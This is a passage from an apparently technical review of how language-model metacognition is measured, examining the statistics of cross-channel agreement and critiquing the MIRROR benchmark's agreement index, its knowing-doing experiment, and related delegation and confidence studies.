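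We can put these pieces together to find the MCI of this ideal model. We assume that:

- it skips at Wang's threshold of 0.5;
- the easier task is always a certain success, so the threshold for choosing the harder task is also 0.5;
- it bets 10 when its chance is above 0.5 and 1 when it is below;
- the tool never fails and the model treats a call as costing a tenth of a point, so it answers alone only above 0.9;
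- it hedges a little more with each step down in its chance of success.

Skips, task choices and bets split the questions identically, so those three pairs correlate at 1. Tool calls correlate with each of the three at 0.33. Hedges correlate with each of the three at 0.87 and with tool calls at 0.52. The average across all pairs is 0.71, so a model with perfect self-knowledge could have an MCI that low. A different assumption about the cost of a tool call would change this figure. Subtracting a real model's MCI from 1 therefore doesn't measure how far the model falls short of perfect self-knowledge.

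### Noise in the signals

Suppose now that the model's choices depend not only on its estimates but also on accidents, such as a slight change in wording that alters a close decision. *Reliability* is how consistently a channel gives the same reading when a researcher repeats a question. In classical test theory, it is the share of the variation in a signal that comes from real differences between questions rather than from noise. A reliability of 0.4 means that 40% of the variation comes from those differences.

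Noise in either channel pulls their correlation towards zero, which statisticians call *attenuation*. If the noise in one channel is unrelated to the noise in the other, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one channel × reliability of the other).

If two estimates correlate perfectly but are measured through channels with reliabilities of 0.4 and 0.5, their observed correlation is √(0.4 × 0.5) = √0.2, or about 0.45. A researcher who knows the reliabilities can recover the true correlation by dividing the observed correlation by √0.2. An observed correlation of 0.2 here implies a true correlation of 0.2/√0.2, or about 0.45.

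Reducing the noise by averaging repeated readings is better than correcting for it afterwards. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of *k* readings has a reliability of *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), where *r* is the reliability of one reading. Asking each question four times would raise a reliability of 0.4 to 0.73 and one of 0.5 to 0.80. The same perfectly correlated estimates would then show a correlation of 0.76 instead of 0.45.

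Reliability is hard to measure in a language model. Wang ran the main experiments at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most probable next word. Repeating a prompt would then mostly produce the same reply, so measured reliability would be close to 1 even if a trivial rewording would reverse half the decisions. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, also used temperature 0 when they asked 20 models yes-or-no questions about their own ability, and they acknowledge that a reply may reflect only a slight preference for one answer. To get a useful figure, a researcher would have to sample at a higher temperature or paraphrase the instructions. The effect of Moon's paraphrases on abstention suggests that wording could be a large source of noise.

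The correction also fails when the noise is not independent across channels. All the channels use the same question text, so an ambiguous sentence may make a model skip the question, call a tool and hedge. The usual test for noise doesn't detect the resulting agreement, because it recurs every time the researcher repeats the question.

### Channels that never vary

A model that answers every question gives the opt-out channel a column of ones. Its correlation with any other channel is undefined. Calculating a correlation means dividing by the spread of each signal, and this one has no spread. (Min-max scaling breaks down as well, because the range is zero.)

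The researcher then has to decide how to treat the four undefined pairs out of ten. If the other six correlate at 0.5, leaving out the undefined pairs gives an average of 0.5, and counting them as zero gives 0.3. Neither choice is obviously right. A model that never skips may have a single accurate estimate of its competence and an extreme policy on when to skip, so counting the pairs as zero would wrongly lower its score. Leaving them out would base its score on fewer channels than other models' scores.

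If a model skips only one question in 200, the correlation between skipping and another signal can be calculated, but it depends entirely on that one question. For verbal confidence, Ghosh and colleagues decided in advance to require at least three distinct values within a group of questions. This rule excluded a base model (one not trained to follow instructions) that used almost no labels except those for "certain" and "no idea". The rule suits a five-point scale, but it would exclude all data on skips and task choices, which have only two possible values. For these channels, a minimum number of questions in the rarer category would be more suitable.

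### Pooling easy and hard subjects

Suppose a model gets 100 easy arithmetic questions and 100 hard geography questions. In each of two channels, it answers 90% of the arithmetic questions and 10% of the geography questions. Within each subject, the questions it declines in one channel are independent of those it declines in the other.

| | Answers in both | Answers in one only | Answers in neither | φ |
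|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81 | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Geography | 1 | 18 | 81 | 0 |
| Both together | 82 | 36 | 82 | 0.64 |

Within each subject the channels don't agree at all, but pooling the subjects gives a correlation of 0.64. This reflects real agreement that geography is hard, but it doesn't show that the channels agree about particular questions. A model could produce the same correlation by following a crude rule such as "decline geography". Wang defines the MCI for each model rather than each subject, so differences between MIRROR's eight subject areas can contribute to it. Ghosh and colleagues likewise attribute most of one pooled correlation of 0.83 to differences in difficulty between their groups of questions.

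Pooling questions across subjects can also hide agreement. If a model is best at arithmetic but habitually uses a calculator for it, its tool calls will be concentrated in a subject where it rarely skips questions. The pooled correlation between tool calls and skips could then be negative, even if the arithmetic questions the model skips are the ones for which it most needs the calculator.

The obvious solution is to calculate the correlations within each subject and average them, but this needs more questions. When two signals are unrelated, their correlation in a sample of 200 questions typically differs from zero by about 0.07. Splitting those questions evenly across eight subjects leaves 25 in each, and the typical difference rises to about 0.20. Averaging across subjects cancels much of this error, but a single subject's correlation is too noisy to support strong conclusions.

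### Partial correlation

Even within one subject, some questions are harder than others for almost any model. This *shared difficulty* can produce agreement without self-knowledge, since a model might recognise a hard question by its length or its obscure vocabulary. A *partial correlation* measures the agreement that remains between two signals *x* and *y* after accounting for a third variable *z*:

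partial correlation = (*r_xy* − *r_xz* *r_yz*) / √((1 − *r_xz*²)(1 − *r_yz*²)).

Here *z* could be the share of other models that get the question wrong, negated so that it rises with confidence. If skips and bets correlate at 0.5 with each other and each correlates at 0.6 with *z*, the partial correlation is (0.5 − 0.36)/0.64 = 0.22. More than half of the original agreement came from knowing which questions are hard in general. The rest could be *model-specific self-knowledge*, information about a model's own competence beyond what shared difficulty predicts.

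A correlation that remains after controlling for difficulty could also be an artefact of measuring difficulty badly. Suppose two channels reflect shared difficulty and nothing else. If each correlates with difficulty at 0.7, they correlate with each other at 0.49, and controlling for a perfect measure of difficulty would reduce the partial correlation to zero. If the measure has a reliability of only 0.5, the partial correlation is 0.32, which a researcher might mistake for self-knowledge. A difficulty score based on three or four other models could well be this noisy.

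Partial correlation also assumes that the relationships are roughly linear, and it can remove real self-knowledge along with shared difficulty. A fairly typical model fails mostly on the questions that other models fail on, so even estimates based on its own knowledge will resemble shared difficulty, and the partial correlation will discard most of their variation. A low value therefore indicates little evidence of knowledge specific to this model, though its estimates may still be accurate.

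### Tetrachoric correlation

The ceiling on φ arises because a yes-or-no choice records only whether an estimate is above a threshold. A *tetrachoric correlation* is meant to recover the correlation between the underlying estimates. It assumes that each choice depends on whether a hidden continuous variable is above a threshold, and that the two hidden variables follow a joint normal distribution (the two-dimensional version of the bell curve). The researcher sets the thresholds from the answer rates, then finds the correlation that would produce the observed two-by-two table.

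Moran and Whiting used this method to compare models, because two models can agree perfectly about which questions are hard and still have a low ordinary correlation if one answers yes more often. The same reasoning applies to two channels of one model. A tetrachoric correlation is high when the disagreements go in one direction. In the ten-question example, the model never answers a question under the double penalty that it skipped under Wang's payoffs, so every disagreement goes the same way and the estimate is 1.

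However, ten questions are far too few to justify that, because the empty cell could easily be luck. *CFA with binary variables in small samples* gives an approximate formula that adds 0.5 to each of the four counts before estimating the correlation. The formula gives 0.78 for the ten-question example and 0.99 for 1,000 questions in the same proportions (300, 200, 0 and 500). So the same pattern of choices supports a strong conclusion only when there are many questions. φ does not reflect this difference, since it is 0.65 in both cases.

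Karl Pearson introduced the tetrachoric correlation in 1900, and statisticians have argued about it ever since. Udny Yule objected that it assumes a hidden normal variable behind categories that may not have one. Ekström proves in *The Phi-Coefficient, the Tetrachoric Correlation Coefficient, and the Pearson-Yule Debate* that when the answer rates are fixed, each value of φ corresponds to exactly one tetrachoric correlation, so the tetrachoric correlation extracts no additional information from the table. It converts φ to a different scale, and the accuracy of that conversion depends on the assumption of normality.

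For skips, a hidden estimate with a threshold is at least plausible, since a points-maximising model would behave that way. But whether models have such an estimate is close to what we want to find out. If a model skips because a question contains an unfamiliar symbol, there may be no continuous estimate behind the choice. The method also becomes unstable when a model says yes to almost everything or almost nothing. Moran and Whiting treated their results on three of six benchmarks as exploratory because the table of tetrachoric correlations indicated that normality did not hold. On two of those benchmarks, the table implied negative variances, which are impossible for real variables.

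### One-factor models

A unified self-model predicts a pattern across all ten correlations, and a *one-factor model* tests for that pattern directly. Each signal is the sum of a common factor, multiplied by a number called the channel's *loading*, and a remainder that is unique to the channel. After we standardise the signals, the correlation between two channels should equal the product of their loadings:

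*r_ij* = *λᵢλⱼ*.

Suppose the five channels have loadings of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. The predicted correlations range from 0.63 for the two strongest channels to 0.12 for the two weakest, and average 0.33. The MCI is low even though all five channels depend on the same source, because some depend on it only weakly.

Another model's skips, task choices and bets might correlate with one another at 0.8, and its tool calls and hedges might also correlate at 0.8, with no correlation between the two groups. Four pairs at 0.8 and six at zero average 0.32, almost the same MCI. No set of five loadings can produce this pattern, because skips and tool calls would both need nonzero loadings to correlate within their groups, and they would then correlate with each other. A factor analysis would find two sources here, but the MCI would barely distinguish the two models.

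The one-factor test needs more than three channels. Five channels give ten correlations from which to estimate five loadings, leaving five degrees of freedom to test the fit. Three channels give only three correlations for three loadings, so one factor fits almost any pattern of positive correlations. A language model that never skips and always calls a tool has only three usable channels, so its data would provide little evidence about whether its signals share one source.

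A strong factor can also appear by chance. To guard against this, Moran and Whiting shuffled each model's yes-or-no judgements across the questions 100 times, which preserved the model's proportion of yes judgements but broke any connection with the other models' judgements. They then compared how much variation the largest factor explained in the real and shuffled data. A researcher could do the same with channels by shuffling each channel's column of data separately.

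If the five channels share a single factor, it could be the model's estimate of its own competence, but task difficulty or a tendency to be cautious about certain topics would also push all five in the same direction. A second factor wouldn't refute a unified self-model. The standard one-factor model assumes that the variation the factor doesn't explain is unrelated across channels. But bets and hedges both come during or after the answer, while skips and task choices can come before it, so each pair might share some extra variation because of timing alone.

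### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Psychologists faced a related problem with questionnaires. Two tests of anxiety may correlate because both measure anxiety or because both rely on self-ratings. Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed measuring at least two different traits with at least two different methods and comparing all the correlations in one table, the *multitrait-multimethod matrix*. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate well, and better than measures of different traits by the same method.

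The five MIRROR channels are different methods of measuring one trait, the model's own competence. To use Campbell and Fiske's design, a researcher would have to add a second trait, such as the competence of a smaller model with different strengths. The researcher would use one set of prompts to have the model skip or bet on its own answers, and another to have it skip or bet on behalf of the smaller model. The table gives invented correlations for three possible results.

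| Pair of signals | Own competence | Channel habits | Shared difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own skips and own bets | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Own skips and skips for the smaller model | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Own skips and bets on the smaller model | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.45 |

In the column for own competence, the model's skips agree with its bets much more than with the skips it makes for the smaller model. In the column for channel habits, the model skips much the same questions whichever model has to answer them, perhaps because it reacts to the word SKIP together with some feature of the question. Shared difficulty is the hardest pattern to detect without this design, because own skips and own bets correlate at 0.50, the same as for a model that knows its own competence, and an index like the MCI uses only correlations of that type. The other two rows show that the model makes almost the same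 judgements about a different system.

The design roughly doubles the number of prompts, and it works only if the two models fail on different questions. If they fail on the same ones, accurate judgements about each would correlate highly, and the result would look like an effect of shared difficulty. The comparison between rows also assumes that the signals have similar answer rates and reliabilities. For example, if a model skipped 10% of questions for itself and 40% for the smaller model, φ between the two sets of skips could not exceed 0.41. The low correlation would then look like evidence that the model distinguishes its own competence from the smaller model's.

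## The MIRROR benchmark: five channels on the same questions

MIRROR appears to be the only benchmark with a published score for agreement across five behavioural channels, so nearly all the direct evidence comes from one paper. Wang collected the data between January and March 2026 and released the paper in April as a preprint intended for NeurIPS 2026. No other group appears to have repeated the measurement.

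### Questions and models

The question bank has 5,000 multiple-choice questions, 625 in each of eight subjects: arithmetic, logic, language, facts, procedures, and spatial, temporal and social reasoning. Three language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) wrote the questions, and Wang kept a question only if at least two of three verifier models agreed on the correct answer. Wang then tested 16 models from eight developers, from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to two DeepSeek models with 671 billion. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the only proprietary frontier model among them, and none comes from Anthropic.

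Each channel presents the same question in a fresh conversation at temperature 0. Wang argues that this controls for difficulty, so any disagreement between channels must come from the prompt format. Using the same questions does rule out differences in the questions as a cause of disagreement, but shared difficulty could still make the channels agree.

It is unclear how many questions each model answered in all five channels. Asking all 16 models all 5,000 questions in every channel would require 400,000 replies, but Wang reports only about 250,000 across all eight of the benchmark's experiments.

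The accuracy figures are also odd. A model that sees four options can get 25% right by guessing, yet Phi-4 and gpt-oss-120b got only 28% right in free answers, and the best model got 51%. Twenty people in a pilot scored close to the maximum. The pilot may have used easier questions, or the scoring program may have missed correct answers in the models' prose. Human labels for 50 items from this experiment matched the automated labels 86% of the time, and Wang attributes most of the disagreements to errors in reading the reply. The agreement score doesn't use an answer key, so wrong marks can't affect it directly. Wrong marks matter much more for Experiment 9, described below, which uses free-answer accuracy to decide what each model is bad at.

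### The agreement scores

Wang reports the MCI, the average rank correlation over all ten pairs of channels, for eight models.

| Model | MCI |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.356 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.165 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.110 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.096 |
| Mistral Large | 0.071 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.012 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.031 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.061 |

The mean is 0.09, or 0.05 without DeepSeek R1. Wang interprets the scores as "genuine inter-channel agreement" because they are "nonzero" and vary across models. But five unrelated signals would also produce nonzero scores that vary, by chance. Two of the eight scores are negative, which is hard to describe as agreement.

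If the channels were unrelated, a correlation between two of them over *n* questions would typically differ from zero by about 1/√*n*, and the MCI, which averages ten such correlations, by about 1/√(10*n*). With 100 questions that is 0.03, so the bottom three scores could easily be chance. With 1,000 it is 0.01, and Gemini's −0.061 would reflect a real but tiny tendency for the channels to disagree. Wang gives neither the number of questions behind each score nor a confidence interval.

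DeepSeek R1's score of 0.356 is too high to be due to chance for any plausible number of questions, so its channels mark some of the same questions as hard. We can't determine why from the score, because Wang pools all eight subjects and doesn't control for shared difficulty.

### Missing models and an extra one

Only seven of the eight models in the table are among the benchmark's 16, so the other nine have no score. Wang says that the table covers models with "sufficient multi-channel records", although the design has all 16 models answering in all five channels. The omissions may well not be random. If a model never skips a question, four of the ten correlations are undefined, and if it doesn't follow the required format, the program can't read its replies. Either behaviour could keep a model out of the table, and both are related to what the benchmark is meant to measure.

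The eighth model, Qwen 3 235B, has the second-highest score even though Wang lists it as excluded because every call to it failed. The calls may have failed only in Experiment 9, since the documentation mentions data from this model in another experiment and advises leaving it out of Experiment 9 specifically. The row may also be mislabelled, since the roster contains a different Qwen model. Removing the row lowers the mean only slightly, to 0.08.

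### What the Kendall scores suggest

Wang also calculated the index with Kendall's correlation instead of Spearman's. The results are almost identical (for DeepSeek R1, 0.342 instead of 0.356), which suggests that many of the signals take only a few values. The two correlations are equal when both signals are yes-or-no, but Kendall's is about two-thirds of Spearman's when both are finely graded and weakly related. When one signal is yes-or-no and the other is graded without ties, Kendall's is √(2/3), or about 0.82, times Spearman's, however strong the relationship.

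Skips, task choices and tool calls are naturally yes-or-no, while bets and hedges could be graded. If bets and hedges were finely graded and all ten pairs were equally strongly related, the Kendall index would be about 0.86 times the Spearman index. In Wang's data, the ratio is 0.97 when we add up the scores of all eight models.

So the bets and hedges probably have many ties too. A model might bet 8 or 10 on nearly every question, and its answer to a multiple-choice question may contain no hedges. Wang may also have reduced the ten-point bets to high and low before the analysis, which would explain why the benchmark's documentation calls them binary.

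This is an inference from averages, and the same result could also arise if the bets and hedges are graded but unrelated to anything else. Their pairs would then add almost nothing to either index, and the yes-or-no channels would determine both. In either case, most of the agreement seems to come from coarse signals, so the ceilings on yes-or-no correlations apply to these scores.

### The checks that leave out a channel

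Wang also recalculated the MCI leaving out one channel at a time and compared each new ranking of models with the original. The correlation with the original ranking was 0.771 without wagers, 0.793 without free answers and 0.701 without a channel labelled only "layer2". Leaving out wagers also changed the sign of one model's score. Wang concludes that no single channel determines the ranking.

These correlations probably don't describe the eight models in the table. With eight models and no ties, a rank correlation can take only certain values, such as 0.762 and 0.786, and none of the three reported values is among them. Of the model counts up to 16, only 14 allows all three. In the same passage, Wang mentions 14 models with stable scores in Experiment 3, where models predict their performance on tasks that combine two subjects. The checks probably come from that experiment, in which case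 we have no such checks for the published scores.

Even for the right models, correlations of this size would be weak evidence. Dropping one of five channels removes four pairs and leaves six, so the new score shares most of its ingredients with the old one. Suppose all ten correlations were pure noise, with the same variance *v* across models. The average of all ten would have variance *v*/10, the average of the remaining six would have variance *v*/6, and their covariance would be *v*/10. The two averages would then correlate at

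(*v*/10) / √((*v*/10)(*v*/6)) = √0.6 ≈ 0.77.

The reported values of 0.70 to 0.79 are about what we would expect if the channels had nothing in common.

Wang doesn't publish the ten separate correlations or the reliability of any channel. Oliveira (2026) does specify a minimum reliability for *The Metacognitive Probe*, a different set of five behavioural tests for language models, but still describes the result as "not a validated metacognition scale". Wang plans to release MIRROR's prompts, code and trial records publicly, which would let anyone calculate the ten correlations and check how many questions each score is based on.

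### Experiment 9: does self-knowledge guide action?

Wang considers the MCI a secondary measure. The paper's main result is the *knowing-doing gap*, the claim that models can roughly identify where they are weak but don't act on it. If that is right, channels that record actions could disagree even if the models have a good estimate of their own competence, because they fail to use it.

Experiment 9 has 597 tasks, each with two parts from different subjects. The main analysis uses the 297 tasks that are identical for every model. The model can answer each part itself, call a tool or defer. A subject is weak for a model if the model's free-answer accuracy in that subject is below its median across the eight subjects. The *confident failure rate* is the share of weak-subject parts that the model answers itself and gets wrong.

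| Condition | Who decides, and with what information | Confident failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The model, without extra information | 0.600 |
| Own scores | The model, after seeing its MIRROR scores | 0.605 |
| Scores and instruction | The model, after also being told how to act on them | 0.514 |
| External routing | A program, using the scores | 0.143 |

Showing models their scores made no significant difference (*p* = 0.90). Adding an instruction lowered the rate somewhat, and the drop was statistically significant. Routing lowered the rate by 76% from the baseline, and Wang concludes that the bottleneck is control rather than monitoring.

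Much of the last drop follows from how the confident failure rate is defined. The program sends weak-subject parts to another person or tool, and a part that the model doesn't answer can't count as its failure. The rate would fall just as much if the recipient always got the part wrong. When Wang applied the routing rule to the baseline records in a separate analysis, the confident failure rate was exactly zero.

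That analysis also compared routing by subject with methods that judge each part separately. When Wang sent away 48.4% of the parts according to a confidence threshold, the confident failure rate fell from about 63% to 31.7%. Sending away the same share at random would leave about 63% × 0.516, or 33%, so the confidence signal was hardly better than chance at picking out the failures in weak subjects. For our purposes, this is more interesting than the result Wang emphasises, which is that routing by subject sent away the same share and left no failures. Wang presents that result as showing that confidence-based methods do worse, but the rate counts only weak subjects, which are exactly the ones that the subject rule sends away.

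### Routing to someone who makes mistakes

A fairer measure of routing is what Wang calls system success, the share of all parts that end up with a correct answer, whoever gives it. On a sample of 540 routed parts, the people and tools that received them were right 50.2% of the time. At that accuracy, system success rose from 37.3% to 47.5%, a gain of 10.2 percentage points. The gain would be 25.1 points if the people and tools were right 80% of the time and 35.0 points if they were always right.

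We can estimate where the 10.2 points come from. The program routed 49.9% of parts. With perfect helpers, success was 72.3%, so the other 22.4 points must have come from parts the models kept. If the models answer those parts equally well without routing, the remaining 14.9 points of their original 37.3% came from parts the program would have routed. The models were therefore right on about 45% of the parts they kept and 30% of the parts the program would have routed.

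Sending the same number of parts to helpers at random would have raised accuracy by about 6.5 points, because half the work would have been done at 50.2% accuracy instead of 37.3%. So nearly two-thirds of the benefit comes from the helpers being more accurate than the model. Choosing the weak subjects adds another 3.7 points, which is still useful and shows that accuracy by subject carries over from one set of tasks to another. Routing would lower accuracy if the helpers were right less than 30% of the time.

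### How much the models knew

The evidence for the "knowing" half of the knowing-doing gap is weaker than the evidence for the "doing" half. Wang identified the weak subjects by marking the models' answers, without using the models' own signals. The condition in which models see their scores tests whether they use information someone else collected about them, so a model could fail it whether or not it had any self-knowledge.

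Wang's evidence that models have partial self-knowledge relies heavily on the MIRROR gap, the difference in accuracy between wagers and free answers. However, a model can be more accurate in one format without knowing anything about its own competence. In a test planned in advance, the gap did not predict confident failures after controlling for raw accuracy (partial correlation −0.044, *p* = 0.557). Wang takes this as a sign that knowing and doing are separate, but a measure unrelated to self-knowledge would give the same null result.

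The same problem affects the *Knowing-Doing Index*, which Wang treats as a secondary diagnostic:

index = MIRROR gap − (1 − confident failure rate).

Wang interprets a negative value as a failure to act on self-knowledge, and 13 of the 16 models have negative values. But a model with a MIRROR gap of 0.17 gets 0.17 − 1 = −0.83 if it never fails confidently, and 0.17 − 0 = +0.17 if it fails on every weak-subject part. The better-behaved model therefore gets the value that is supposed to indicate a failure to act on self-knowledge.

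Wang's comparison with people is also inconclusive. The twenty participants in the pilot had a confident failure rate of zero, against 0.387 for the best model. But they also got nearly all the ordinary questions right, so they had no really weak subjects and could have avoided failure simply by answering correctly.

### How stable the results are

Wang reran part of Experiment 9 at a temperature of 0.7, using 100 tasks and five models. This is the paper's closest thing to a repeated measurement, and the baseline changed a lot.

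| Model | Baseline failure rate, temperature 0 | Baseline failure rate, temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.907 | 0.260 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.787 | 0.390 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.688 | 0.570 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.625 | 0.430 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.550 | 0.270 |

Mistral Large went from the worst of the five to the best. Wang suggests that random sampling occasionally produces a right answer to a question the model would otherwise fail. But sampling should also make some right answers wrong, and it seems unlikely to remove more than two-thirds of a model's failures. The smaller set of tasks may explain part of the change. Whatever the cause, a single run at temperature 0 is a poor basis for ranking these models. Routing still reduced failures by 44% to 96% at the higher temperature, as we would expect from how Wang defines a failure.

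The average reduction of 76% from routing also depends on how Wang handles missing data. About 28% of the parts in Experiment 9 have no result because the call to the model failed, and Wang's tests suggest that these gaps are not random. Counting every missing result as a wrong answer lowers the average reduction to 55.5%. Under one set of assumptions about the missing results, the reduction could be anywhere from 12% to 78%. At temperature 0, the baseline rate varies from 0.502 to 0.706 across analyses, depending on how Wang defines a weak subject and treats missing results. The direction of the effect is the same in all of them, but 76% is near the top of the range of estimated reductions.

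### Agreement and confident failure

Seven models have both an MCI and a baseline failure rate, so we can check whether models whose channels agree also fail confidently less often. DeepSeek R1 has the highest agreement and the lowest failure rate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro has the lowest agreement and, at 0.937, the second-highest failure rate of all 16 models. The rank correlation between the two measures across the seven models is −0.71. This is not statistically significant by the usual threshold, which with so few models requires a correlation stronger than about −0.79.

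Differences in how readily models answer could explain the link between a more unified view of their own competence and safer decisions. A model that almost always answers for itself will have a high rate of confident failures. Its skips and tool calls will also vary little from question to question, which limits how strongly they can correlate with anything else. A more cautious model would do better on both measures even if it had no better self-knowledge. Wang could test this explanation by publishing how often each model skips and calls a tool.

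Research on other tasks gives some support to the claim that models often fail to act well on doubts about their answers. Petrova, Burden and Wynne tested 12 frontier models and 460 people in *MetaLoop*, using seven tasks that involve monitoring uncertainty, acting on it and learning from feedback. They found that accuracy did not predict metacognition and that highly accurate models routinely approved their own errors. The study used its own tasks, so its results don't replicate Wang's agreement scores.

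## Other experiments that set one channel against another

Wang compares five channels, while other researchers have compared two or three ways of eliciting a model's confidence. Some check whether channels agree across questions, for example whether a model bets little on the questions it skips. Others check whether the models that do well on one channel also do well on another.

Comparing channels across models can give a different result from comparing them across questions within one model. Suppose cautious models skip more questions and place lower bets than bold ones. Skipping and betting will then correlate strongly across models, even if each model's low bets coincide with its skipped questions no more often than chance. Only the comparison within one model measures cross-channel agreement.

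### Delegating and passing

Before playing Ackerman's Delegate Game, each model takes a baseline test in which it must answer every question itself instead of handing some to a teammate. The questions are 447 hard multiple-choice science questions from GPQA and 500 short-answer questions from SimpleQA about obscure facts. Ackerman also made a short-answer version of the science questions and a multiple-choice version of the factual ones, to separate the effect of format from that of subject.

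He then tested whether a right answer at baseline predicts the decision to answer in the game. Since a model could delegate sensibly based only on how hard a question looks, he used a partial correlation that controls for surface features such as the question's topic, length and share of non-alphabetic characters. For models that return the probabilities of their words, he also controlled for the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would get the question right. Many of the remaining correlations are statistically significant, but the highest across 17 models and four question sets is 0.3, and few models show a clear effect on all four sets.

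This figure could be too high, because the models may use surface features that Ackerman didn't measure. It could also be too low, because correctness is a poor measure of confidence. A model can guess correctly, or have good reason to be confident and still be wrong. He therefore also used *entropy*, which is zero when a model puts all its probability on one answer option and highest when it gives every option an equal share. On the multiple-choice sets, the partial correlation between baseline entropy and the decision to answer or delegate is nearly 0.5 for the best model.

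Models didn't gain much from this ability. A team that delegates well should get more questions right than either member would alone. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team did so on any question set, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA.

All these correlations compare one channel with a separate measurement, so they don't show whether two channels agree. Ackerman comes closer by comparing delegating with passing in the Pass Game. The results were broadly similar, though the model's guess about college-educated people predicted passing better than delegating, by 0.07 in AUROC. Baseline entropy predicted delegating slightly better than passing, by 0.036, but this difference was just short of statistical significance (*P* = 0.057). Ackerman's analysis compares two implicit signals across questions only indirectly, because it relates each of them to a third variable and doesn't report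 whether a model passes on the same questions it delegates.

The indirect comparison leaves the agreement almost completely open. Suppose that delegating and passing each correlate with entropy at 0.5. If they have nothing else in common, they will correlate with each other at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If they do share other influences, or other influences push them apart, the correlation can lie anywhere in the range

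0.5 × 0.5 ± √((1 − 0.5²)(1 − 0.5²)) = 0.25 ± 0.75,

which runs from −0.5 to 1. Two channels can therefore both follow the same measure of uncertainty and still tend to mark different questions as hard.

A model's general willingness to answer does seem to carry over from one game to the other. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the same project, found that Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too much, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash delegated too little. The same general pattern appeared when the models could pass but not delegate. This comparison of implicit signals across models shows a stable response policy. A model that is reluctant to answer in both games may still be unable to predict which questions it would get wrong.

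### Delegating and self-reports

Ackerman also asked the models how confident they were that they would get each question right, and had them choose from eight ranges, from under 5% to over 90%. In most cases, these self-reports depended more on surface features and less on baseline entropy than the decisions to delegate did. He thus compares an implicit signal with a self-report across questions, again by relating each to third variables.

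Part of delegation's advantage over self-report may come from the teammate, rather than from choices revealing more than statements do. The self-report prompt has no teammate, and passing, which is a choice without a teammate, showed a similar weakness.

### Anticipating one's own answer

The Second Chance Game tests a different kind of self-knowledge. A model sees a question from the baseline test again, without its earlier answer. The prompt says that answer was wrong, whether or not it was, and tells the model to choose a different one. To do this reliably, the model has to work out which answer it gave the first time.

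Models sometimes change their answers just because the prompt is different. Ackerman therefore ran a neutral version, which says that the earlier response was lost in transmission and asks the model to choose again. His score is

(change rate in the game − neutral change rate) / (100% − neutral change rate).

If a model changes 20% of its answers under the neutral prompt and 50% in the game, it scores 30/80, or 0.375. Many recent models scored above zero, but even the best changed their answers only about half as much as they should have.

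A model could also score above zero without anticipating its earlier answer, and Ackerman checked for three such strategies. A model that chose at random would do no better than chance on questions it had previously got wrong, but nearly all the models did better. A model that picked an implausible option would rarely choose the one it had ranked second at baseline. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know* reports that four models chose that option in 44% to 73% of the cases where they changed their answer, compared with 33% for a random choice among the other three options. A model could also make its choice noisier, which would raise its entropy. Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash had higher entropy in the game than at baseline, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o had lower entropy.

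Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini passed every check on both multiple-choice sets. The models that delegate well are partly different. According to the interim report, Grok 3's decisions to delegate followed its baseline accuracy on all four question sets, while GPT-4.1's followed it only weakly. Ackerman concludes that anticipating one's own output is a separate and rarer skill than assessing one's confidence. He bases this on a comparison across models and gives no correlation between the two games.

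The difference is weak evidence about whether a model has one estimate of its own competence, since the Second Chance Game doesn't require such an estimate. A model might predict that it will answer B without being able to judge whether B is right. It might also recognise that it can answer a question before it has the answer, which Ackerman compares to having a word on the tip of one's tongue.

Ackerman's results also give reason to doubt that the models anticipate their answers as people would. Someone who can foresee their own answer would fail to change it mainly when they weren't sure what it had been, so uncertainty should make changes less frequent. But in every model Ackerman could check, higher baseline entropy made a change more likely.

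### Keeping an answer and betting on it

Cacioli ran his Metacognitive Monitoring Battery on 20 models. It has 524 items in six tracks, including attention and social reasoning. Five of the tracks, with 452 two-choice items in total, follow each item with prompts to keep or withdraw the answer and to bet on it. He sorts the models into three profiles by their withdrawals.

| Profile | Rule | Models |
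|---|---|---|
| Blanket confidence | Keeps at least 95% of answers | 5 |
| Blanket withdrawal | Keeps at most 10% of answers | 1 |
| Selective sensitivity | Withdraws wrong answers at a rate at least 15 percentage points above that for right answers | 8 |

The paper does not assign the other six models to any of these profiles overall. Moving the thresholds between profiles by five percentage points reclassifies nine or ten of the 20 models. A model's profile also varies by subject. Claude Sonnet 4.6 withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones, by 8 percentage points on one track and 93 on another.

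Cacioli (2026), in *Screen Before You Interpret*, later reanalysed the same data after finding errors in the grading and recording of one track. Two of the five models labelled "blanket confidence", Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, withdrew wrong answers measurably more often than right ones. A third, Gemini 3.1 Pro, kept 23 of its 24 wrong answers, but the new method requires at least 35 wrong answers to certify blanket confidence, even if the model keeps all of them.

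Keeping and betting are two implicit signals about the same answer, so this part of the battery comes closest to measuring cross-channel agreement. The paper on the battery doesn't report how well the two decisions match from item to item. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (Cacioli, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 across models between how well a model's withdrawals separate right answers from wrong ones and how well its bets do. The reanalysis replaces that paper, and the 0.88 may be inflated because the software recorded DeepSeek R1's refusals to answer as wrong answers that R1 kept and bet on. This error made R1 look extreme on both measures, and one extreme model can greatly inflate a correlation across 20 models.

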